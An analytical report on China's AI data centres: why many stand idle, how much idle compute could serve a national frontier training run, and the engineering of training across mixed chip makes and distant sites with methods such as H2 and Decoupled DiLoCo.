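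Local governments cancelled 11 data-centre projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, started a national review, examined new projects more strictly and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted developers to show that they had a buyer for the computing power and would reach a minimum level of use.

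The review slowed the least promising projects but not the overall boom. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centres in use and nearly 400 planned or under construction, according to Huxiu. Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026) reports that official AI capacity reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up 146% in a year.

### Why customers stay away

Guo Jin of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences finds in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* (2026) that demand for a data centre depends heavily on who made its chips. Centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are fully booked, and some Nvidia-class cards still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. Most centres with chips from smaller makers stand idle. Customers would have to rewrite and retest their software for these chips, often with few tools and little support, so they prefer to wait for chips they already know.

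Size is a separate problem. Guo reports that centres with fewer than 500 cards (accelerators) mostly lose money in a price war. Among those with about a thousand, the best keep their chips 60% to 85% busy, but most of the state-owned ones and those in western China manage only 25% to 45%. Small sites are even worse for training, because storing one copy of a trillion-parameter model could take up most of the memory of a few hundred weak cards.

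A larger site helps only if its chips can exchange data quickly. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) argues that a 1,000-card cluster with slow connections and crude scheduling may get less done than a well-tuned 200-card one. Many local governments bought the cards, which count towards their petaflop targets, but gave less attention to the network between them.

Connections between sites are often slow and expensive. Hanso reports that renting a private line of one gigabit per second costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, which can be three quarters of the total cost of a computing task. One exchange of gradients for a trillion-parameter model would take about four and a half hours over such a line. Some routes are also indirect. Data from the Qingyang cluster in Gansu travels west to Lanzhou before going to the eastern cities.

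The west is also far from most customers. It has 33% of China's AI compute but only about 11% of demand, by Guo's figures, and a signal from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. That is too slow for a self-driving car, but it should hardly bother someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot's answer, and it makes no difference to a training run within one western data centre. Distance hasn't kept customers out of Inner Mongolia either, where Ulanqab has attracted large technology companies with cheap power and fairly close links to Beijing. But in three of the official clusters further west and south, companies had filled only 34% to 41% of the racks, and many centres stored data instead of processing it.

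Ulanqab's success suggests that who runs a data centre may matter more than where it is. Guo describes local governments that put up a data centre and wait for tenants, as they would with an office block. But AI customers expect engineers who can tune software and replace failed chips. Economic Daily reports that staff at one centre did not know the chips' basic software, and utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers moved in and raised it above 80%.

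A determined government could fix this cause faster than the others. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, predicted in March 2025 that Beijing would hand failing sites to more capable operators, according to AIwire (2025). In November 2026 Economic Daily was still recommending that local governments bring in professional managers, so such handovers had evidently not happened on a large scale.

### What "30% utilisation" means

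The headline figures make the surplus look larger than it is. Guancha distinguishes five measures that people call utilisation: the share of racks with equipment in them, the share of equipment switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of a training cluster's computing power goes into useful training, and how much capacity customers pay for. A hall with empty racks counts as underused on the first measure, but those racks contain no chips. Huxiu mentions a western site with a hall for 100,000 Chinese cards and less than 20% of the racks filled, where a national project would find mostly floor space.

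Even where the chips exist, 30% utilisation does not leave 70% for someone else. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, splits the 30% into two parts in Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). On average, the chips have work to do for only half of their capacity, and they do that work at 60% of their rated speed:

0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

A pool could take over only the idle half of the chips. If it ran them no better than current operators do, it would gain another 30% of the total rated speed. The remaining 40% is lost to inefficiency, and scheduling would not recover it.

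The other common figure, 36.8%, comes from the industry ministry's think tank, which counted about 3.8 billion card-hours of AI computing available in 2025 and 1.4 billion used. Just 434,000 cards running all year (8,760 hours) could supply 3.8 billion card-hours, whereas Zakaria's count implies about 4.8 million AI chips inside China. Even allowing for chips that arrived late in the year, the survey seems to cover only a small part of the stock, perhaps capacity that its owners offer for rent. It cannot support the claim, which Guo and Economic Daily both make, that more than 60% of the whole country's AI compute is idle.

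That claim also conflicts with Guo's own account of which chips are idle. By Zakaria's count, Chinese makers other than Huawei had supplied only about 204,000 H100e, or 11% of the compute inside China. If Nvidia and Ascend chips really are fully booked, the idle share of the national total cannot be much more than 11%. The claim and the account could both be true if customers have booked many Nvidia and Ascend chips without keeping them busy. Guo does report that servers in clusters of 10,000 cards or more are only 25% to 40% utilised.

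### Has demand for inference filled them?

Demand for AI computing in China has risen sharply. Li (2026), in *从1000亿到500万亿*, reports that Chinese AI services processed about 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day in early 2024 and about 500 trillion a day in June 2026. Alibaba's chief executive said that almost every card in its cloud servers was in use. One leading model developer stopped taking new subscribers because it had nearly reached the limit of its computing power. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing rose 130% in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's rose 95%.

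It is harder to tell whether this demand reached the weak centres. Commentators in October and November 2026 still described them as idle, but the 36.8% they quoted was from 2025, before most of the latest growth. Zhang's 30% average is more recent, from a conference in mid-2026, but Zhang works for a cloud company that competes with these centres and did not say which centres the average covers. There seems to be no newer national survey.

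The reports still show a fairly consistent pattern. Huxiu describes top operators running at 90% to 95% of capacity while many small centres remain at 20% to 30%. More demand for inference will not help a centre whose chips cannot run popular models well or whose staff cannot keep the chips running. So inference has probably absorbed most of the spare capacity that a frontier project would have wanted, while much of the unsuitable capacity is still idle. As software for Chinese chips improves, paying customers are likely to claim more of the remainder, so the idle reserve may shrink just as it becomes more usable.

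### How much idle compute would suit a training run?

The reserve shrinks quickly in a rough calculation. The cautious version below starts from the 2.4 billion card-hours recorded as unused in the 2025 survey. That equals 274,000 cards idle all year, or about 100,000 H100e at the average speed of chips in China.

A generous estimate of the idle compute starts from the working figure of 2 million H100e inside China. Guo puts the carriers' market share at 28% and the public cloud companies' at 25%, and finds most of the idle capacity among the rest, which are independent operators and local state-owned platforms. If their 47% of the market is also 47% of the compute, they hold 940,000 H100e. By Zhang's figures, half of that, or 470,000 H100e, is idle at any given time.

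| Idle compute remaining (H100e) | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100,000 | 470,000 |
| Nvidia or Ascend chips | 30,000 | 270,000 |
| At sites with 10,000 cards or more | 7,500 | 135,000 |
| With fast enough networks | 4,000 | 110,000 |

The first filter removes chips from smaller makers, whose software is least ready for a large run. The cautious column keeps only 30% of the idle compute, an assumption consistent with Guo's finding that these makers' centres account for most of the idleness. The generous column subtracts all 204,000 H100e that the smaller makers had supplied, as if all their chips were idle, and rounds the result.

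There is even less evidence on site size. According to Gao Kang's Xinhua article *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards at the end of 2025, but nobody has published how much of the idle compute they contain. The table assumes a quarter in the cautious case and half in the generous one. The last filter keeps only sites with fast connections between their chips and a high-capacity line to the outside, which are assumed to hold half of the remaining compute in the cautious case and 80% in the generous one. More than 85% of China's AI compute is in the hubs and the three power zones, where the state is building such lines, so 80% is conceivable but optimistic.

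The result is between 4,000 and 110,000 H100e, or 0.2% to 5% of the compute in China. The upper end is about what OpenAI used for its largest run of 2024, but the state would have to assemble it from two incompatible makes of chip at a dozen or more sites. The true figure is probably closer to a few tens of thousands. The generous column assumes that smaller operators have 270,000 H100e of Nvidia and Ascend chips sitting idle, which seems unlikely when large companies complain of shortages and rent chips in Malaysia.

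Both columns also assume that a training run could use all the idle time. A centre at half load may have half its chips free for months, or it may have every chip busy by day and free at night. Only the first kind of centre suits a training run, which needs the same chips continuously. To keep chips free around the clock at the second kind, the network would have to move customers' jobs to other centres. Gao expects that service to start among selected participants in the next five years.

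Moving ordinary cloud work to the idle centres could help a national project more than using the idle chips directly. The carriers and public cloud companies hold roughly 1.06 million H100e on the same assumptions, most of it in better data centres. If the network shifted a tenth of their ordinary workload to the idle centres, it would free about 106,000 H100e of good compute, as much as the generous estimate. The weak centres would run small jobs that suit them instead of training a frontier model. But the cloud customers would first have to move their software to chips they have so far avoided, even when operators offered them for free.

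## Can one model be trained on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips?

Engineers can train one language model on several makes of chip at once, and Chinese researchers have done it with a thousand chips or more. Nobody has publicly done it at close to the scale of a frontier run. The Chinese state would have good reason to try, because by Zakaria's count Chinese-made and American-designed chips each supply about half of the compute inside China, and a run that used only one kind would leave out about half of the pool.

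### Separate software

Most developers write their training code in PyTorch, an open-source toolkit. PyTorch passes each calculation to software from the chip's maker, which is CUDA for Nvidia and CANN for Huawei. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often find CANN unstable and poorly documented. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other big customers to move their training code from CUDA to CANN and keep it running.

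Each maker also has its own communication library, the software that its chips use to exchange gradients and other data. Nvidia's library works only with Nvidia chips, as Kumar, Temura and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating LLM training workloads for heterogeneous compute and network infrastructure*, so Ascend chips cannot use it to exchange data with Nvidia chips.

The easiest workaround is to copy the data from the chip to the server's ordinary processor, send it to the other server's processor, and copy it to the chip there. This works with almost any chip, but the extra copying is slow. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetCCL*, avoided the extra copying by letting network cards read and write the chips' memory directly. They linked Nvidia A800s to chips from three other makers, which they do not name.

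Links between different makers' chips ran at 86% to 98% of the speed of the slower maker's own library when the chips only had to pass data along. Averaging gradients reached 71% at best, because the chips also have to add numbers together and no single program for doing that runs on every make of chip.

Wang and colleagues then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two Nvidia servers and two servers of another make. The four servers together were 56% faster than the Nvidia pair alone and 64% faster than the other pair alone, or about 80% as fast as the two pairs' separate speeds added together. With eight servers, that percentage fell to about 60% at best. Some of that loss comes from spreading a small model over more servers, and would probably occur with identical chips too.

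### Slightly different numbers

An operator is a basic calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The same operator can give slightly different results on different chips, because chips round their sums and each maker adds the numbers in a different order. The standard 16-bit format, for example, can represent 2,048 and 2,050 but not 2,049. If a chip adds 1 to 2,048 and then adds 1 again, it gets 2,048, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 2,050.

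Most of these differences are harmless on their own, but they make real mistakes harder to find. When two chips give different results, engineers have to work out whether the cause is ordinary rounding or a faulty operator.

### Unequal speed and memory

In a cluster of identical chips, developers can give every pipeline stage the same number of layers. In a mixed cluster, an equal split would leave the fast chips idle while the slow ones finish. Giving the fast chips more layers would reduce the idle time, but extra layers need extra memory, and fast chips don't always have more of it.

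Two chips from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's paper on H2, a system for training on mixed chips, illustrate the problem. One does 182 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) and has 96 GB of memory, while the other does 512 TFLOPS and has only 32 GB. For a model with 80 layers, dividing by speed gives:

80 × 182 ÷ (182 + 512) ≈ 21 layers for the slow chips

80 × 512 ÷ (182 + 512) ≈ 59 layers for the fast chips

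Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and the cluster has 16 chips of each kind. At 16 bytes per parameter, each layer takes up 14 GB, so 59 layers need 826 GB. The 16 fast chips have 512 GB between them, enough for at most 36 layers, which leaves 44 for the slow chips. The slow chips then take more than three times as long as the fast ones to process each piece of text. As a result, the fast chips sit idle about 70% of the time, and the cluster runs at less than half of its chips' combined speed.

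Spreading the model over more chips would free memory on each one, but the chips would have to exchange more data. Real training runs have even less memory to spare, because chips also store activations, the intermediate results used later to compute the gradient. Chips can discard activations and recompute them later, which saves memory but takes more time.

In *MemX*, Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026) measured the same problem on two real chips, whose ratings match those they give for Biren's BR104P and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Dividing a 32-layer model between the chips in proportion to their speed (21 layers and 11) ran out of memory. Dividing it in proportion to their memory (8 and 24) worked but reached only 55 TFLOPS, less than either chip achieved alone (70 and 86). Their software therefore accounts for both speed and memory, and lets only the chips that are short of memory recompute their activations.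 They tested it on four Nvidia A100s and 16 chips from two other makers.

### Early attempts

Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory ran into most of these problems in 2021 with ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a Chinese language model with 260 billion parameters. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on Nvidia V100s at Baidu and on up to 1,920 Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng. Gao Wen, whose timetable for the national computing network appeared above, was a co-author. Dividing the model differently to suit the Ascends and using 22% more chips more than doubled the training speed. But the paper does not report that the two clusters worked on the same run at the same time. The developers may have moved the model between the two makes of chip without using both at once.

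Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) combined different makes of chip in *HETHUB*. One cluster had 128 AMD chips and 640 chips of an unnamed make. Assigning the two kinds different numbers of model layers made each training step 19% shorter than assigning them equal numbers. In other tests, mixed clusters reached up to 97.5% of the maximum performance calculated from each chip's own performance. One of these clusters included Nvidia chips, but it had only two servers. Xu and colleagues also listed differences in operator accuracy between chips as a problem, which they left for others to solve.

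### How H2 works

The Shanghai AI Laboratory took on all three obstacles. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, built the system in four parts.

The first is a common version of PyTorch. A developer adds one line to the training code, and the software translates each instruction for whichever chip is in use. It has standard definitions for more than 300 operators, along with tools that compare the chips' results, first for single operators and then for a whole model.

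To test this, Tang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion parameters for 300 steps on each of four kinds of chip, and compared the loss (the model's prediction error) with the loss from the same training on an Nvidia A100. The average gap ranged from 0.39% to 1.22%, depending on the chip, within their limit of 1.5%. This is a reasonable check for serious problems, but a full run has many thousands of steps, over which small errors could still build up. The chips also ran separately, so the test does not measure the accuracy of a mixed run.

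The second part connects chips directly, much as HetCCL does. The direct connection cut the delay in sending a message about tenfold on average, compared with going through the servers' processors. The benefit to a whole training run was smaller, because chips can compute while data is on its way. Going through the processors made each training step 10% longer.

Third, H2 runs each pipeline stage on a single type of chip. Figures from Kumar and colleagues for a 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips help explain why. Tensor parallelism exchanges data about 350 times per step. Data parallelism exchanges data only twice, but sends 4.4 GB on average. Pipeline parallelism needs about eight exchanges of 67 KB each, so the boundaries between stages are the easiest place to join different types of chip. All copies of a stage run on the same type, so different types never have to average gradients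 with each other.

H2 puts the chips with the most memory at the start of the pipeline, because the early stages have to store activations for several pieces of text at once while they wait for the later stages to finish.

The last part is an automatic search for the best division of work. It decides how many layers each type of chip gets, how many chips share a layer, how many copies of the model to run, and which chips recompute their activations. The software first times each type of chip on a single layer. It then rejects any plan that would overfill a chip's memory and picks the remaining plan with the shortest predicted training step. The search took 12 seconds for 1,408 chips. Dividing the layers evenly instead made each step take 26% longer.

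### Why the mixture beat its parts

Tang and colleagues tested the whole system on a model with 100 billion parameters. For a baseline, they first trained the model on 256 chips of each type separately.

| Chip | Rated speed (A100 = 1) | Memory | Tokens per second, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5–1 | 96 GB | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5–1 | 64 GB | 143.7 |
| C | under 0.5 | 32 GB | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5–2 | 32 GB | 99.5 |

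Chip D has the highest rated speed but is only the third fastest in practice. It has too little memory to hold all the data structures used in training, so some of them had to be kept in the server's main memory.

The researchers then combined all 1,024 chips in one run and compared its speed with a baseline, the sum of the four separate speeds. The run reached 104% of the baseline, and a run with three types of chip reached 109%. The best result, 116.37%, must have come from one of the runs with only two types, which used up to 2,432 chips.

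In the paper, "superlinear" means that the mixed cluster did more than its parts did separately, combined. This was possible because the separate clusters ran inefficiently. Chip B, for instance, had to recompute its activations when it trained the model alone. In the mixed run, chip A handled the early stages, which need the most memory, so chip B could spend that time on useful work instead. A larger cluster of B chips might also have avoided some of the inefficiency, so the result does not show that mixed clusters are better in general.

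The gain also depended on processing more text per step. In the favourable tests, the batch grew in proportion to the cluster, from 2 million tokens to 8 million for the four-type run. With the batch kept at 2 million, the four-type run reached only 77% of the baseline and the three-type run 90%. A smaller batch gives each pipeline less to do, so its chips spend more of each step waiting for the first pieces of text to arrive and the last to clear. A cluster of identical chips would also lose some speed this way.

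The H2 tests do not show Nvidia and Chinese chips working together at this scale, because the four chips are unnamed and the A100 was used only for comparison. The tests that definitely included Nvidia chips used either a few dozen chips at most or small models. In *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) reached up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system, but with models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

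### Dividing the data instead of the layers

Moving layers between stages is a crude way to balance a cluster. If each stage has five layers, adding or removing one changes its workload by 20%. *ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead runs several pipelines, each with its own copy of the model, and gives the faster ones more of each batch of text. If one pipeline is one and a half times as fast as another, it can take 600 out of 1,000 pieces of text and the slower one 400, so that both finish together. This largely avoids the memory problem, because each pipeline processes its share a little at a time, so a larger share does not need more memory.

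On clusters of up to 1,024 chips, ETH trained models up to twice as fast as two earlier systems. Its loss stayed within about 0.1% of theirs over 2,000 steps of training a 70-billion-parameter model. This test was longer and more reassuring than H2's.

But Yu and colleagues mixed generations of chip from the same maker, either three versions of the Ascend 910B or Nvidia A100s with cheaper Nvidia cards. Chips from the same maker already share most of their software. If Yu's method were used across makers, Nvidia and Huawei chips would have to average gradients with each other at every step, an obstacle that H2 avoids. With HetCCL, that averaging ran at 71% of the slower maker's speed.

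ETH is therefore most useful for joining old and new Ascends, which would help pool the chips that Beijing controls most directly. It is less useful for adding the private companies' Nvidia chips.

### From a thousand chips to a hundred thousand

H2's training run on four types of chip processed about 114,000 tokens per second. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the run did about 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s of useful work. At that rate, a run as large as OpenAI's largest in 2024 would take about 140 years. A hundred thousand of the same chips at the same efficiency would take 17 months.

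The chips in a very large run probably would not work as efficiently. To keep the same amount of text per chip, the batch would have to grow to about 780 million tokens. Yu and colleagues put the batch for DeepSeek's V3 model at about 251 pieces of text per layer. With 61 layers and 4,096 tokens per piece, that is roughly 60 million tokens. As batches get much larger, the extra text adds less and less to what a model learns from each step. H2's less favourable results, with the batch held constant, may therefore be the better guide to such a run.

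Failures also become much more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip, with its share of the network, stopped a run once every 50,000 hours (nearly six years), a cluster of 1,024 chips would stop about every two days, and one of 100,000 every half hour. After each failure, engineers or their software have to replace the faulty machine and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Baidu had already automated this for ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but HetCCL adds no failure handling beyond what each chipmaker's own library provides.

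A mixed cluster also needs spare machines of every type. If an Ascend server fails and only Nvidia servers are free, the software has to divide the model again. Meng and colleagues point out that running close to the memory limit is risky too, because a brief spike in memory use can stop the whole run.

Debugging may be the hardest part to speed up. When training slows down or the loss jumps, the cause could be the data, a failing chip, a network fault or any one of several makers' software. Some makers do not publish the code that outside engineers would need to find the cause, and Huawei's engineers can't fix a rival's chip. Every software update can also change how fast a chip runs, which changes the best way to divide work among the chips. A cluster of 100,000 identical chips has many of the same problems, but its operators need help from only one chipmaker.

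A large mixed run may still be possible, since a state project could order the chipmakers to cooperate and give engineers a year to get it working. Published evidence suggests that a run on several thousand mixed chips is feasible now. A run on 100,000 would itself be a research project and could delay the model.

### Giving each kind of chip its own job

A project can avoid most of these difficulties by using only one make of chip in each training run. (Methods in which groups of chips train separately for long stretches also work with mixed hardware.) Building a frontier model involves several kinds of work, which suit different chips.

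Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. Most developers follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The model writes these attempts, called rollouts, one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so fast memory matters more than fast arithmetic.

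This favours chips like the H20. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes tests on 24 H20s and 24 H800s, in which the H20s were too slow for training but suited to rollouts. *RollArt* (2025) describes a similar arrangement that also uses ordinary processors to run the software the model practises on.

The chips that produce rollouts and the chips that train on them exchange much less data than chips within one training run do. The rollouts are mostly text. The training chips occasionally send back a new copy of the model, about 2 terabytes for a trillion parameters, instead of exchanging gradients every few seconds. *HetRL* (2025) proposes spreading the work over different kinds of chips in different places.

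Expensive hardware can still sit idle if the rollout chips wait for each new copy of the model and the training chips wait for the next rollouts. Both can keep working if the training chips accept rollouts from a slightly older version of the model, but rollouts from much older versions are less useful for training. Small numerical differences between makes of chip also matter here, because the training chips have to calculate how likely the model was to write text that another make of chip produced.

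Dividing rollouts among several kinds of chip is also an open problem. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) reports that some existing systems assume all rollout chips are the same. But these are scheduling problems, and a bad schedule wastes time without corrupting the model.

Generating artificial training data and serving customers are even easier to separate, because each chip, or small group of chips, can run its own copy of the finished model independently. Blablová and Rahman report that ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to divide their chips this way, using Huawei's for inference and keeping their Nvidia chips for training.

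The country's stock of chips suits this division quite well, partly by luck. Dean estimates that only about 40% of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to training runs. Zakaria counts about 687,000 H100e of American-designed chips other than the H20, or 38% of the compute inside China. H20s and Chinese-made chips supply the other 62%. A project could use the first group for training and the second for nearly everything else. Reinforcement learning has probably moved more of the work to rollouts since 2024, and that shift would suit the H20s and Ascends.

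So the state could use both the Nvidia and the Chinese chips without solving the problem of mixed training. It would still have to bring enough of those 687,000 H100e together for one pretraining run. About two thirds of them are smuggled chips, and the rest belong mostly to rival companies with data centres in different parts of the country.

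## Can one training run span data centres hundreds of kilometres apart?

Nvidia has trained a model at two sites about 1,000 km apart and lost only about 4% of the speed. The test used about 3,000 chips, whereas a Chinese national run might need 100,000 or more, spread over many more sites. The state could in principle link those sites by cable instead of moving the chips. How well that works depends on how much data the sites exchange and how often.

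### Latency and bandwidth

The simplest way to divide a run between sites is data parallelism, which puts a full copy of the model at each site. If the sites did not average their gradients, the project would end up with several different models, each trained on only part of the data.

Training across distant data centres depends on the connection's latency, which is the time a signal takes to arrive, and its bandwidth, which is how much data it carries per second. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 km of fibre, and engineers can't shorten that delay. But operators can increase bandwidth by using more fibres or sending more colours of light through each one.

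The 2-terabyte gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 16 terabits. Two sites with a 10 Tbit/s link in each direction would need this long for one exchange:

16 Tbit ÷ 10 Tbit/s = 1.6 seconds

The 5 milliseconds of latency hardly matter by comparison.

How much a 1.6-second exchange slows training depends on how long each training step takes. Suppose the two sites have 100,000 H100e in total, running at 30% of their rated speed, and use a batch of 60 million tokens, about the size of DeepSeek V3's. If a trillion-parameter model uses all its parameters for each token, a step takes about 12 seconds, so waiting for the exchange would make the run 13% slower. But many leading Chinese models, including V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a trillion-parameter model used a tenth of them, the arithmetic would take only 1.2 seconds per step,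 but the 2-terabyte gradient would still take 1.6 seconds to exchange, leaving the chips idle more than half the time.

Developers can hide part of the delay by sending the gradients for some layers while the chips are still computing the others. They can also buy a faster link. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes one pair of fibres can carry 51 Tbit/s, so a 10 Tbit/s link would use about a fifth of a pair's capacity. The one-gigabit lines that many Chinese data centres rent are ten thousand times slower than a 10 Tbit/s link.

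### Exchanging gradients at every step

Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, expected construction times, permits and electricity supply to push the largest runs beyond one site.

Nvidia tested training across two sites with Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters. It used 1,536 chips in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, and compared the result with 3,072 chips in Chicago alone. The two-site run reached over 96% of the single-site speed, with the chips doing useful work at 49% of their rated speed, down from 51%. A signal's round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice as long as 2,000 km of fibre would need, probably because the cables did not take the direct route.

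Nvidia's software first combined the gradients within each site, so the long link carried only the combined results. It sent these in chunks while the chips were computing. The test is good evidence that distance alone is not a serious obstacle. But both sites belonged to one cloud company, Oracle, and used the same kind of Nvidia chip with Nvidia's own software.

Meta has used far more chips over much shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has run training jobs on about 100,000 chips across several buildings since it trained Llama 4. Almost all messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, so the buildings were probably less than 20 km apart.

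To study longer distances, Li and colleagues connected clusters through spools of up to 500 km of fibre and simulated the 100,000-chip workload. In the simulation, raising the latency of each link from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond (about 200 km of fibre) made each step about 7% longer when the buildings used data parallelism. When the network also lost 0.02% of its data packets, the same increase in latency made each step 30% longer. The sender must resend a lost packet and everything after it, and it takes longer to discover the loss over a long link. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as those inside a building.

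Latency also becomes a problem when software sends many small messages in sequence. In a simulation with groups of 1,024 chips, each group passed small pieces of the gradient around a ring, and every hop between buildings added to the delay. A few milliseconds make little difference if they are added once per training step, but they add up when this happens hundreds of times. Combining the gradients within each site first, as Nvidia did, avoids most of this delay.

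The best way to split training between sites also depends on the type of model. Li and colleagues compared data parallelism between clusters with pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers at different sites. With the bandwidth between clusters cut to a sixteenth of the full amount, data parallelism was 28% faster for an ordinary 17-billion-parameter model. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster, because adding experts increases the size of the gradient but not of the results passed between layers. A Chinese project might therefore prefer to split a mixture-of-experts model by layer, at least between two or three sites.

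Epoch AI has described a much larger, hypothetical design that would link 23 sites in the eastern United States with 4,800 km of fibre. It would use 10 gigawatts of power, enough for about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each site would be near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, exchanging gradients after each training step of about 5 seconds.

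Epoch AI wanted each exchange of gradients between data centres to take less than 250 milliseconds, so that the run would be at most 5% slower. Latency takes up only 24 milliseconds of this, but the gradient is so large that each link needs 6,000 Tbit/s, thirty times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the data centres, excluding chips.

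In this design, laying the cable costs about $60,000 per kilometre and the switches cost about $5 million per site, so a new 1,000 km link between two sites would cost roughly $70 million. A Chinese state project could afford that, and the state carriers already have fibre between the main computing hubs. But Epoch AI assumes new sites built for the run, with the latest chips and fast internal networks. It expects companies to prefer single large sites where they can get enough power, because several sites complicate the work and a future training method might need more communication.

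### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

A project with slower lines can exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of ordinary steps, called inner steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. This difference is called the outer gradient.
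4. The sites average their outer gradients.
5. An outer optimiser uses the average to update the starting parameters, and every site continues from the result.

With M sites, starting parameters θ and parameters θₘ at site m after the inner steps, the average is:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Averaging the two models would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also uses momentum, so earlier updates affect the new one. If those also lowered the parameter, the optimiser might lower it further, perhaps to 0.90. The developers found that this produced much better models than simple averaging.

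In the trillion-parameter example, 100 inner steps take about 20 minutes. The two sites exchange 2 terabytes once every 20 minutes instead of every 12 seconds, so average traffic falls from 1.3 Tbit/s to 13 Gbit/s. Even if training paused during each exchange, a 100 Gbit/s line would slow the run by only 13%, the same as the 10 Tbit/s line did with an exchange at every step.

But the copies diverge while the sites train separately, so averaging them does not give exactly the same result as ordinary training. Too many inner steps or too many sites can produce a worse model. Basic DiLoCo also sends all its data in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while the chips continue training.

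### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both of these versions, a slow or broken site still holds up the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's next version, which removes most of that waiting. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains continuously and sends fragments of its model to a central program. The program can proceed with only one learner's fragment, but it first waits briefly for others. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, then sends the updated fragment back to all the learners. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the current state from a working one.

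The researchers tested ordinary (dense) models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, and mixture-of-experts models that used 2.8 or 3.8 billion parameters at a time. With eight learners, the results were close to those of conventional training. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% for conventional training, but was slightly worse on images (55.3% against 56.2%). They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), training ran about as fast as in a single data centre, over connections of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s.

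Google also says this run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distance. The researchers call the comparison "somewhat contrived", because nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for the conventional run, which any serious project would do.

The bandwidth figures for more sites come from simulations. For a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with steps of one second, conventional training needed 198 Gbit/s to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s, or 0.84 Gbit/s with the outer gradients compressed from 16 bits to 4. That compression raised the model's error by 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%. A trillion-parameter model would need about 200 times the bandwidth for the same step length, or roughly 170 Gbit/s with 4-bit compression. China Telecom's newest fibre equipment can carry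 800 Gbit/s on a single wavelength of light.

For the failure tests, Douillard and colleagues simulated very large clusters in which each chip failed about once a year, and applied the same pattern of failures to real training on roughly a thousand chips. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training.

| Simulated chips | Conventional, must stop for repairs | Conventional, can continue with fewer chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight learners |
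|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

The 58% is a fairer baseline for the 88% than the 27% Google uses in its announcement. The system in the first row is closer in size to a Chinese pool, and there the method gains ten percentage points. The failures did not noticeably harm the model in either case.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine different generations of chips. In one test, half the learners used Google's TPU v6e chips and half used the older v5p. The slowest learner was 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added random differences in speed. Waiting for every learner at each exchange reduced goodput to 84%. Waiting for only one kept all the chips busy but made the model much worse, especially on images. The grace period kept the chips busy and produced a model about as good as waiting for every learner did.

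These chips all came from Google and shared most of their software, so the test was easier than combining Nvidia and Huawei sites would be. But the central program runs on ordinary processors, so learners with different makes of chip would not need a common communication library. That would avoid one of the main difficulties of mixing makes within a site, although the chips' arithmetic would still differ slightly.

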